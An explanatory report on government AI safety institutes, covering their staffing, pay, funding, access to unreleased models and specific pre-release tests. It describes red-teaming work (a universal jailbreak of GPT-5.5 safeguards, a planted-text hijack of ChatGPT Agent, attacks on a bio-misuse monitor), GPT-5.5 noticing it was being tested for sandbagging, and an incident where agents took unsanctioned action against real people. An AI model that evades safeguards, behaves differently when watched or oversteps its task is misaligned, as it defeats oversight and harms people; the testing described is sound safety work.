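# Technical research inside government AI safety institutes

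## What government AI safety institutes are and what they publish

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and Japan, Singapore, Korea, Canada and France followed with smaller ones. Their scientists and engineers run experiments on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes before the models' public release. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It covers the harms that security officials fear most: help with hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that act outside their operators' control.

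### Why governments hired their own researchers

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023, first progress report). AI companies had nearly all the expertise. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's policy paper setting out its plan for the institute, says that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the leading companies and that nobody outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

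Rishi Sunak (2023), then UK prime minister, argued for a state institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that developers were competing to build the best models and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

The complaint that AI companies mark their own homework would, on its own, justify any independent tester, such as a university or a charity. One non-profit, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The argument for a government tester in particular is that an evaluator needs to know how people build weapons to judge whether a model's answer would really help somebody build one, and states keep much of that knowledge classified.

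Sunak had another reason, which did much to shape the institute. He did not want to regulate yet, and asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. The UK therefore developed the ability to test AI systems before it had any law for the tests to support.

Some people doubted that a government could do this work. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get it right, and the taskforce quoted him in its report as a challenge. It responded by hiring researchers, and after eleven weeks it put their combined frontier experience at more than 50 years, a crude measure. AISI, the institute that grew out of the taskforce, had about 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by autumn 2026. But government researchers still need a company's permission to use an unreleased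 model, and the institute's founding paper acknowledged that its work would depend on such access.

### The institutes and their names

The UK launched its institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as a permanent version of the taskforce. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names.

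The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, announced at the same UK summit, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it at NIST, as Chris MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

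The latest change came in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", an order whose effects at NASA Josh Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described. NIST now styles the centre CAISSI, and the heading of the centre's own page gives the long form: *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Readers who know "superintelligence" as the word for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability should set that meaning aside here. NIST writes "commercial SI systems" where it wrote "commercial AI systems" a few months earlier, and means the same products. CAISI remains the name on much of the centre's published work, and below it stands for the American body in all three periods. (Canada's institute happens to have the same initials.)

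| Country | Founded | Parent body | Present name | Main type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI Security Institute | Model evaluations, test software, research papers |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Model assessments, measurement guidance |
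| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Japan AI Safety Institute | Guidance documents |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Testing methods, joint tests |
| Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Korea AI Safety Institute | Evaluations and risk research |
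| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funded research |
| France | January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Evaluation and research by existing public laboratories |

The parent body listed for the UK may be out of date. In October 2026, UK AISI still described itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT. But the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also jointly issued *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the October speech in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), set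 out his plans.

These bodies also meet as a group through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024. Its ten members are the seven countries in the table plus Australia, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

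### What a test involves

The basic unit of the work is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model several hundred chemistry questions and score the answers automatically, or give it access to a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. An evaluation produces a measurement, and someone else has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam.

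In the break-in test, the model works as an agent. It uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps, and it chooses each step itself. Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An expert can grade a chatbot's answer, but an agent may work for hours and leave a record too long for anyone to read in full. An agent can also do real damage if the simulation is not fully isolated from real systems.

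Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform well. They can write better prompts, supply better tools or let the model run for longer on more computing power. In 2026, when UK AISI researchers raised the usual caps on the computing power that agents may use in a test, both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier changed. This dependence on elicitation makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or the testers gave up too early.

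Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. They complicate testing, because a model that refuses to explain a toxin may still be capable of explaining it in detail. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model can do, and separately test how well the finished product's safeguards withstand attack.

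Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The institutes therefore track how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In summer 2026, UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap persists, defenders will have perhaps half a year between testers first seeing a hacking skill in a closed model and that skill becoming available to everyone.

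### Five kinds of published work

The public output falls roughly into five kinds, and a reader has to trust each for different reasons.

Readers have to take less on trust with test software than with the institutes' other publications, because anyone can read the code. The main example is Inspect, an evaluation framework that UK AISI released as open source in spring 2024. It sends prompts, gives the model tools, runs conversations over several turns, and uses another model to grade the answers. A company or university can use Inspect to repeat a government test if it has the test's questions and access to the model.

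Reports on single models get more attention from the press. In spring 2026, UK AISI published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute found that the model was among the strongest it had tested and was the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. A report like this covers one model under one level of elicitation, and it can become outdated within months when a newer model comes out.

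Trend reports compare many such snapshots over time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of testing. One headline figure, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, is that models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, compared with less than 9% two years earlier. A rise that large is unlikely to be noise, but the exact rate of improvement is less certain, given what UK AISI later found about caps on computing power. If testers allow newer models to run for longer, some of the improvement comes from the longer runs.

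Methods and guidance documents explain how to test or manage AI. They are the speciality of NIST, which has written standards for other industries for decades. In late 2026, NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Smaller institutes can also contribute guidance without access to secret models. Japan AISI, for instance, has published a framework for responding to AI incidents. It is based on the assumption that incidents will happen, and organisations can use it to check whether they can observe what a system is doing and contain it when it misbehaves. Guidance documents mostly record expert judgement, so their quality depends on the practice they draw on.

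The institutes' research papers go through the usual scientific publishing process. In December 2025, for example, the journal *Science* published a UK AISI study of how conversational AI persuades people, based on large-scale experiments. Outside referees check these papers, unlike most of the institutes' blog posts, but the process takes time, and the models in a study are usually old by the time it is published.

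Some publications fit none of these headings. In summer 2026, for example, UK AISI published a report on an incident in one of its own routine cyber tests, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Work that stays private

NIST stated in a May 2026 release that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but NIST's public list of CAISI's output has assessments of only a handful of models, most of them Chinese open-weight ones. The results of the other tests go to the developers and to other parts of government. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements with companies also allow testing in classified settings.

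UK AISI set similar limits early on. The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests, and would publish only selected results, omitting commercially or militarily sensitive material. Both reasons are sound, but the limits also prevent outsiders from fully checking the institute's work. This is awkward because governments founded such institutes to check companies that outsiders could not.

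Ministers see more of the institute's work than the public does. Narayan's written statement to Parliament in September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Downing Street published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, but most advice to ministers is never published.

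The public reports are therefore best read as a selection. If CAISI has published nothing on an American model, it may still have tested the model and found problems.

### Why an institute is not a regulator

Most AI safety institutes lack the legal powers of a regulator. Unlike a medicines regulator, they cannot demand trial data, keep a product off the market or withdraw it later. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions, which stay with the developer.

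CAISI works through voluntary agreements with companies and helps industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST, its tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

An institute can find a flaw and tell the company, which may fix it, or a minister, who may have powers the institute lacks. This can matter a good deal in practice, but it depends on someone else choosing to act. In October 2026, when UK AISI was testing the newest generation of models, Narayan appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He also said the government would legislate where necessary.

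The European Union is the exception in the International Network because it has legal powers over AI companies. Its AI Act, which binds companies selling in the EU, allows the European Commission and its AI Office to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

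## Hiring researchers, paying them and buying computing power

The UK government funded AI safety research before it had hired researchers to do it. In April 2023 it announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million (a foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model). In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor from outside the civil service, as chair. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. That was quick for a new public body, and to staff it the government had to make exceptions to several of its usual rules on hiring and pay.

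### How the team grew

Hogarth recruited senior people first. In its first eleven weeks, the taskforce recruited an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed up professors from Cambridge and Oxford, and announced four research partnerships, according to the progress report summaries on the AI Security Institute's blog. Partnerships were probably the fastest way to start work, since outside groups already had staff. By the end of October 2023, the taskforce had tripled its research capacity and hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Another 23 researchers had joined by February 2024.

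In May 2024, when the team had more than 30 members, Hogarth called it "a startup inside the government" in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" and gave no examples.

The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff. This may not be quite the same group that Hogarth counted as "technical researchers", because "technical staff" can include software engineers. The institute also updates its numbers irregularly, and its blog page still listed "over 30 technical staff" at the end of 2025. The team has roughly tripled since spring 2024, but the public figures don't show when most of the growth happened.

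Some recruits gave up very senior jobs. Geoffrey Irving had led one research team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that one of his reasons was that coordination is important and under-resourced. A government can appeal to this motive without matching other employers' salaries, and the institute's adverts rely heavily on it, promising direct influence on policy and early access to new models.

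### Changes at the top

Senior people have tended not to stay long. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only AI researcher Hogarth found in the department in 2023, left in August 2024 after two years in government (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). In 2025 Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute, at first on an interim basis. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted his appointment as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed AISI's letter to the prime minister. Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, have also left their posts.

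Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Leung had also been the prime minister's AI adviser, so there were two full-time jobs to fill. The Cabinet Office kept Leung on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. This is a new unit at the centre of government and has little in common with the 2023 taskforce besides its name. Ilott now runs it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The government has therefore kept some of the experience that the institute lost.

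In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department, and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

### Pay

Civil-service pay follows grade, and the grades that suit experienced researchers pay far less than they could earn elsewhere. UK AISI keeps the grades but adds a "technical allowance", which is ordinary income. The table gives the full pay scale from the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an advert that closed on 6 September 2026. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, calculated as 28.97% of base salary.

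| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

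At the top level, the allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 salary. The employer makes no pension contribution on the allowance, though, and the pension is one of the better reasons to work for the state. If the 28.97% contribution applied to the whole salary, the employer would pay in about £42,000 a year instead of £21,600.

The totals also don't seem to have changed. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated and apparently older advert for the institute, lists the same £65,000 to £75,000 at level 3, but with a base of £35,720. If the advert is older, the base has since risen by more than £4,000 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit at that level gets a bigger pension but no more take-home pay.

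UK AISI's pay is still generous by public-sector standards. In summer 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a senior data science post in its defence programme at £54,612 to £65,890. The top of that range is about where UK AISI's scale begins. The government was offering up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). UK AISI researchers can usually earn up to £145,000 without such a management job, and the institute will consider paying more for the post of research director.

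The leading AI companies pay more than any of these employers. They also give staff shares, which a government department cannot do, so comparing advertised salaries would understate the gap.

### Vetting, nationality and length of stay

The UK civil service reserves many jobs for people with particular nationalities or immigration status. According to its *Careers* page, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must still meet the usual requirements, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

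Security vetting limits that freedom somewhat. Requirements vary by job, and some jobs need no vetting. Under the institute's general guidance, Security Check clearance, the middle level, usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, but the chem-bio advert lists five years. Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual levels, typically requires about ten. The chem-bio researcher needs both. A virologist who moved to London in 2023 could get a visa to work at the institute but probably couldn't do this job until about 2033.

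In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach people who would not move to London. The office plays no visible part in recruitment now. The careers page lists London and six other British cities as locations, and the chem-bio advert requires applicants to live in the UK and come to the London office three days a week.

The institute can also take people on secondment, which means they work there for a while and keep a job elsewhere. In spring 2024 the UK agreed ways to exchange experts with the American and Canadian institutes, and adverts still mention secondments as an option. In its adverts, the institute asks direct hires to commit to a minimum stay, which was 24 months for the cyber security researcher and only 12 for the research director, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Director*. Recruits may well stay longer, but these minimums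 suggest that the institute expects people to leave after a few years.

Many of these researchers have come from companies whose models they have tested, or will go back to one. This makes conflicts of interest a bigger problem here than in most of the civil service. Hogarth had invested in AI start-ups, and a researcher who leaves an AI company may still own shares in it. Civil servants must declare such interests, and former officials may need approval for a new job. The chem-bio job advert refers applicants to the Civil Service Code but doesn't mention shares in AI companies, so it leaves unclear whether a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI stock may help test an OpenAI model.

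### Computing power

Closed models run on their developers' machines, so the institute needs only access to the models to test them. To run open-weight models or train a model further, it needs chips, either its own or somebody else's. In its founding paper, the UK government listed secure methods of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) among the tools the institute might build.

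Government bodies normally have to put large contracts out to competition, which can take months. The taskforce instead helped to establish a shared national machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, by October 2023. It was the country's fastest supercomputer and part of a £1.5 billion programme of computing for government and academic research. Sharing it spares the institute a purchase of that size, but the institute has to compete with university scientists for time on it. The institute tells recruits to expect "ample compute" without saying how much, and a figure would help readers interpret its test scores for agents.

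AI companies also provide support. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government will depend on the two companies for the lab's main tool while the institute tests their models.

### What the UK money covers

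Ministers have quoted several sums for AI security, and only some of the money is for UK AISI. At the 2025 Spending Review, the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards.

The larger totals cover more than testing. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, the government said the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Before the Budget, the Treasury had listed £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that finds software weaknesses. With the institute's £120 million these come to £415 million,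 so the £500 million must include something else or be counted differently. The institute's share of the £500 million is at most about a quarter. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a figure of more than £700 million, which also includes support for British technology firms.

The Prime Minister's Office put the earlier funding at £200 million, but Reeves pledged £240 million. The two figures may describe different sets of programmes.

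By a rough estimate, salaries are not the institute's main expense. If the £240 million covers the three years for which the Spending Review set day-to-day budgets, it comes to £80 million a year. A hundred researchers, all on the top salary of £145,000, would cost about £17 million a year with pensions. Even after payroll taxes and non-technical staff, much of the budget would remain for computing, contractors and grants. The institute could probably afford to pay researchers more. The grade system, the vetting rules and how far ministers are willing to raise public-sector pay are more likely constraints than its budget.

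### The American centre

The US Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for its institute in the 2024 spending law, less than a tenth of what the UK had given its taskforce a year before. NIST has its own system of broad pay bands, which gives managers more freedom to set salaries than the usual federal grades, but most staff still come under the general federal ceiling of about $195,000 in 2025. UK AISI's top salary is worth almost exactly the same at the exchange rate of October 2026. The ceiling probably makes hiring harder for CAISI than for UK AISI, because AI companies pay more in the US than in London.

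Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. The same month, the news site Axios reported that NIST was planning to lay off probationary employees, the recent hires whom an agency can dismiss most easily. The institute was barely a year old, so its staff were largely recent hires. It is hard to tell from outside how many it lost.

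The centre's present size is also hard to establish. In March 2026 NIST (2026) briefed its outside advisory committee on the centre's work, partners and plans without giving a headcount or a budget. It also asked the committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that it was finding this difficult. Four months later Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director after three months in the job, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026).

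CAISI makes up for its small size by drawing on outside experts. Its TRAINS taskforce gives it access to specialists from the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. It has research agreements with outside groups such as METR, which tests AI agents, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and it reaches more than 290 organisations through a consortium. This arrangement is sensible for judging whether a model's chemistry advice is dangerous, but it depends on other agencies releasing their staff when CAISI needs them.

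### Whether the constraints shape the research

A manager whose staff leave after two years has reason to avoid four-year projects. A small team also gains more from software that others can use and improve, and from paying outsiders to do work it lacks the capacity to do itself. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

UK AISI gets a lot of its work done by people outside the institute. In late 2024 it offered bounties for new tests. In April 2025 it named 20 recipients of grants of up to £200,000 each for research on how society can withstand AI risks, and the Alignment Project later extended this kind of funding to research on keeping AI systems under control. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, counted four shared software tools and said the institute's funding programmes had drawn thousands of proposals. He explained the spending by saying that no single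 organisation can solve AI security, and did not mention a shortage of staff. A much larger institute might well make the same choice, so it is only an inference that UK AISI funds outside work because its team is small.

The argument that short stays lead to short projects is weaker. The adverts and departures show that people move on, but the institute has finished long projects, including two years of comparable tests for its trends report and a persuasion study with more than 76,000 participants. Data and software stay behind when researchers leave. Where the institute prefers quick projects, its purpose may explain this better than its contracts. The institute tells applicants that it wants people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't", and a minister who has to respond to a model next month has little use for a finding that is three years away.

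Vetting has the clearest effect, because the job adverts set out who may do some of the most sensitive work. In summer 2026 the chem-bio team said it would "hugely scale" its evaluations over the following twelve months, but the post it was advertising was open only to people who had lived in the UK for roughly a decade. The team also counted existing clearance as an advantage, along with experience at places such as the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory, Dstl. It will probably end up with more former defence scientists, and fewer recent arrivals from AI companies abroad, than if it had hired on skill alone.

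## How institutes get access to models before release

A closed model runs on its developer's machines, so the developer decides who may use it before release, which version they get and when their access ends. Those choices affect the results an institute reports.

### The agreements

Access is voluntary in both Britain and the United States. The British practice began with a testing agreement at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In May 2024, AISI reported that the leading companies had since engaged with its pre-deployment testing. AISI has also made agreements with individual companies, announcing a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

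CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, said that UK AISI had already tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

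CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release, and let each developer decide whether to reduce or remove a model's safeguards for the tests.

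### Two tests in 2024

Before releasing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI a pre-release version for "a limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes tested the model on biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and also tested its safeguards. They ran separate tests but helped each other with methods and interpreting the results.

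The staff began with a development set, a group of practice tasks that don't count towards the score. They checked the results by hand, looking for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and test environments before running the full set of tests. They then reviewed the results, corrected a few bugs they had missed in the scored tasks, and wrote up their findings. Using separate practice tasks keeps testers from accidentally inflating the score by adjusting prompts on the scored tasks until the model passes.

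For the test of o1 a few weeks later, OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported changing prompts and adding simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tasks, found that some faults remained, went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Even so, they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public model, which probably explains why the institutes tested safeguards on Sonnet but not on o1.

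Cyber experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of o1's hacking attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model could do in real operations. This kind of expertise is a large part of what a developer gets in return for access.

Both companies received the findings before release but did not have to act on them. The institutes declined to judge whether either model was safe or fit to release. They thought the models' scores might be too low, because they had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost and because users with more time would probably find better techniques.

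The institutes published their Sonnet report on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out, and their o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released that model. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Sonnet, so only the American ones were published.

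### GPT-5.5 and a fix that UK AISI could not check

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting the institutes' results itself. The fullest account of the government tests of GPT-5.5 is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026. A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.

OpenAI gave each institute two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. One represented the version it planned to launch, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI tested cyber and biology. Its cyber experts worked with launch versions and switched to the less restricted checkpoint when they hit a refusal. UK AISI tested hacking skills and the safeguards against their misuse.

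UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards, meaning a single attack that gets past them on a range of forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and sent a new version. That version had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

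The fix may still have worked. OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks confirmed in separate campaigns by other outside testers. But those results don't show whether UK AISI's method still worked on launch day, and OpenAI reported no later retest in the card. UK AISI could presumably have settled the question with a few more days and a correctly configured version, but it had no power to delay the launch.

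To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the episode itself, though only in a few lines of a very long document. UK AISI published its own post on the model's hacking abilities within two weeks. NIST lists no report of its own on the model, so the public has only a two-sentence summary of CAISI's cyber findings, written by OpenAI, the company being tested.

Some of the flaws that institutes find can be fixed quickly. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. But when it combined them with a hijacking attack, in which planted text takes control of an AI agent, the attack worked about half the time.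 An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Ordinary software bugs like these are much easier to fix than jailbreaks, because an engineer can find the faulty code and change it.

### What each kind of access allows

Testers who have only an ordinary customer's access, through a chat window or an API, can learn what a customer could get the model to do. But some of the failures they record will be refusals, which don't show whether the model could have done the task.

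Giving testers a version without safeguards solves that problem, and outsiders were already arguing about such access in 2024. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the first model of that name, criticized Anthropic's arrangements for outside testers and noted that Google DeepMind had let its testers turn safety filters down or off. Even without safeguards, the result applies only to the version tested. After UK AISI finished its pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it received a newer checkpoint. AISI reported that this checkpoint did better on cyber tasks and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. If the institute had tested only the first version, its published assessment would have understated the model's cyber capabilities.

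Testing safeguards properly takes still more access. UK AISI spent several months from May 2025 attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI let it use unreleased prototypes, read the company's internal policy on biological misuse and switch off some protections to test the others one at a time. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the monitor, a separate AI model that checks conversations for dangerous content, to see why an attack had failed and adjust it. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

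An attacker doesn't have UK AISI's extra access, so a jailbreak the institute finds with it isn't necessarily one a terrorist would find, as OpenAI has fairly pointed out. The access is meant to help testers find weaknesses quickly. Measuring how hard those weaknesses are for outsiders to find requires a different test, with the bans switched back on.

Testers may also want to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, a private group that tested GPT-5.5 for deception, counted how often the model voiced a suspicion that it was in an alignment test. According to OpenAI, it did so in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on one test of whether it would deliberately underperform, which suggests honest effort, but in about half of those samples it showed awareness of being in such a test, so its good behaviour there may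 not carry over to real use. Testers who saw only the final answers would probably have missed this awareness and passed the model.

The deepest access is to the weights, a model's trained parameters. With the weights, researchers can study what happens inside the model or train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. One safeguard is for developers to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. UK AISI tested this by further training open-weight protein models, and reported in October 2026 that the safeguard worked but might not last if somebody trained the model further. None of the published accounts of the Sonnet, o1 and GPT-5.5 tests mentions access to weights, so they leave unanswered how much work a thief who stole one of those models would need to do to make it dangerous, which security officials would like to know.

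### The June 2026 framework and the export controls

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a second route for the US government to get access to unreleased models. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on the model's hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

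The 30-day window in the order comes before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), instead describe it as 30 days before public release.

CAISI has only a small part in this work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead it and consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticised that arrangement and argued that CAISI, which already has the government's experience in testing models, should lead the evaluations.

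Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the company said it could not comply without shutting the models off for every customer. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce eased the ban on 26 June and lifted it at the end of the month, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lawfare noted that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

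Several critics concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Adam Conner argued this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still under restriction, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In Conner's view, OpenAI had seen what happened to a company that refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about licensing.

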